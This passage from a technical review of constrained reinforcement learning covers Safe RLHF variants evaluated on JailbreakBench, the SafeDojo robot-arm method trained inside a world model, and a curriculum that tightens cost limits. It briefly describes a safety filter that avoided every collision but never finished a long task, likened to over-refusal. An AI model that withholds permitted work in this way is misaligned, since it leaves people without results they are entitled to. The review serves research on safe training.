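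To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained a model with each combination and tested it on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 jailbreak prompts. Human reviewers judged the answers.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed, above the limit | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New classifier | Moving multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
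| New classifier | Fixed, above the limit | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Each change helped, and the gain from using both was larger than the sum of the separate gains. But some of the training data imitates the style of JailbreakBench, which may favour the new classifier.

It is also unclear how much the switch at the limit contributed. The listed settings include limits of −0.4 and −0.5, although the classifier's output can't be negative. Taken literally, these limits would keep the penalty on all the time, and the comparison would be between a heavy fixed weight and a moving one. The negative signs may only reflect a different sign convention.

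Single answers are easier to check after training. Pandit and colleagues had each model write ten answers to each of 80 prompts, then selected the answer with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for any cost above the limit. The selected answer was safe for 76 prompts with their model and for 49 with Safe RLHF. If at least one of the ten answers is within the limit, a large enough penalty ensures that the selected answer is within the limit or only slightly over it, but only according to the cost model.

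Another successor, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. It also describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the original method to models that also take images, and reported gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness.

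### A robot arm that practises in predicted video

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains such a model to move objects without touching obstacles. Training takes place inside a world model, a neural network that predicts the video resulting from the robot's movements, so mistakes do no damage. The world model learned from simulated runs, half of which included collisions.

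A small network estimates the probability of contact at every step, and the cost of a run is the average of the 16 highest probabilities. This reduces a dense prediction to one number per run. GRPO then gives every action in the run the same advantage, which discards the information about when contact was likely. A run with a contact probability of 1 at three steps and 0 at all others has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, which is below the limit of 0.2 on the average cost.

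*SafeDojo* normalises reward and cost separately within each group of runs, then combines them with a multiplier $\eta$:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}-\eta\,\frac{c_i-\text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)}.$$

The real groups have 16 runs, but this example uses eight, each with a cost of 0 or 1. If one run violates the rule, the mean cost is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The violating run gets a cost advantage of about 2.65 and the others get about −0.38. If no runs or all eight violate the rule, every cost advantage is zero.

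Now suppose four of the eight runs complete the task, including the one with the violation. Each of the four has a reward advantage of 1. With $\eta=0.2$, the violating run's total is $1-0.2\times2.65=0.47$. It would be negative only if $\eta$ were above 0.38, so training still reinforces the run, though less than the three safe successes, whose totals are 1.08. The group's average cost is also below the limit of 0.2, so $\eta$ would fall.

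The simpler alternative is to compute $r-\lambda c$ for each run and normalise the result. The weight of the cost advantage relative to the reward advantage is then $\lambda\,\text{std}(c)/\text{std}(r)$, which differs from group to group. In the example it is $0.66\lambda$, but it would be $0.1\lambda$ if the standard deviation of the costs were only 0.05. Separate normalisation keeps the relative weight at $\eta$, but it also magnifies trivial differences. Seven runs with a predicted cost of 0.01 and one with 0.02 produce the same cost advantages as seven safe runs and a collision.

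The table gives the percentage of runs that completed the task, then the percentage that did so without touching an obstacle. The real-robot figures come from 50 trials per method.

| Method | Simulation, training layouts | Simulation, new layouts | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 52.1, 39.0 | 52.1, 43.4 | 20, 10 |
| AEGIS, a filter on movements | 32.4, 28.5 | 33.1, 30.5 | 18, 16 |
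| SafeVLA, constrained training without a world model | 54.3, 45.0 | 56.5, 49.5 | 40, 36 |
| WMPO, a world model without a safety cost | 60.6, 44.9 | 55.8, 46.1 | 52, 18 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5, 53.3 | 57.0, 49.6 | 76, 70 |

The advantage over SafeVLA is clear on the training layouts and on the real robot, but it almost disappears on the new simulated layouts. On one long task, AEGIS avoided every collision but never finished, which is a robot's version of over-refusal.

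*SafeDojo* argues that a fixed penalty depends too much on a weight chosen by hand and doesn't enforce a limit, but its own test gives little support for the moving multiplier. On one task, the robot completed 60% of runs with the multiplier and 68% without it. It completed 48% of runs safely with the multiplier and 46% without it, a difference of one run if each figure comes from 50 runs, as the even percentages suggest. The starting value of $\eta$ mattered much more. Safe completions were 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6, so the designer still has to find a good weight by hand.

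The version that started at 0.2 had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the limit, but the robot touched an obstacle in 28% of test runs on that task. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting the limit on predicted cost doesn't show that the robot will meet the original safety constraint in use.

### Tightening the limit as the agent improves

All these methods limit an average. Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, require every run to stay within the limit $\alpha$, and give no reward to a run that exceeds it:

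$$J^{\alpha}=\Big(\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big)\cdot\mathbf 1\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\le\alpha\Big].$$

Under a strict cost limit, an agent early in training almost never earns any reward. Tzannetos and colleagues keep the sparse reward and loosen the limit during training, rather than adding a shaped penalty. Their software uses recent runs to pick the strictest limit at which the average reward is still at least 0.5, but never one stricter than the final limit. If the agent can't reach 0.5 even without a limit, the software picks the strictest limit that still lets every successful run count, again no stricter than the final one.

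Suppose an agent has to cross a grid without stepping on lava, and its ten most recent runs all reached the goal with 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 steps on lava. The limit on lava steps becomes 3, because five of the ten runs meet it. As the agent improves, the limit falls until it reaches 0. The agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score, but when half of all attempts succeed, this happens in fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

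The proof of this benefit covers a tree with $H$ left-or-right choices, where only the path that always goes left meets the final limit. Training on that limit from the start takes about $2^H$ runs, while the curriculum takes on the order of $H^3$. For 12 choices and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's formula gives about 2,750 runs with the curriculum, compared with 4,096 without it. For 20 choices, the curriculum takes about 12,400 runs, compared with about a million.

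The tree suits the method because costs rise steadily from left to right, so the choice the agent learns under each looser limit is also required under the final one. But if the room-crossing robot were at first allowed ten steps in the forbidden zone, it might learn the shortcut and later have to unlearn it. The method also permits violations early in training, so it is unsuitable where they would cause real harm.

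The curriculum did better than the other training methods on a tree with 12 choices and on lava grids where the final limit was zero. Tzannetos and colleagues then trained language models to solve mathematics problems within a token limit, so the cost was length rather than harm. The table gives results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on simple word problems, run on one laptop.

| Training | Average tokens | Correct | Correct and within the limit |
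|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 77% | 0% |
| None, with an instruction to give only the answer | 104 | 60% | 9% |
| No limit | 121 | 91% | 0% |
| Final limit from the start | 5 | 61% | 61% |
| Curriculum | 3 | 74% | 74% |

Both methods end with the same objective, so the curriculum's 13-point advantage over using the final limit from the start comes from the order of training. The paper also compares the curriculum with random limits, a limit that tightens on a fixed schedule, and a soft penalty on length. The soft penalty came fairly close, but only after its weight was raised from the published 0.4 to 0.9.

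The curriculum helps an agent that rarely succeeds under the final limit. But a robot that already obeys the rule in 99% of its runs passes the 0.5 threshold, so the software applies the final limit immediately, and the remaining violations are as rare and as hard to learn from as before.
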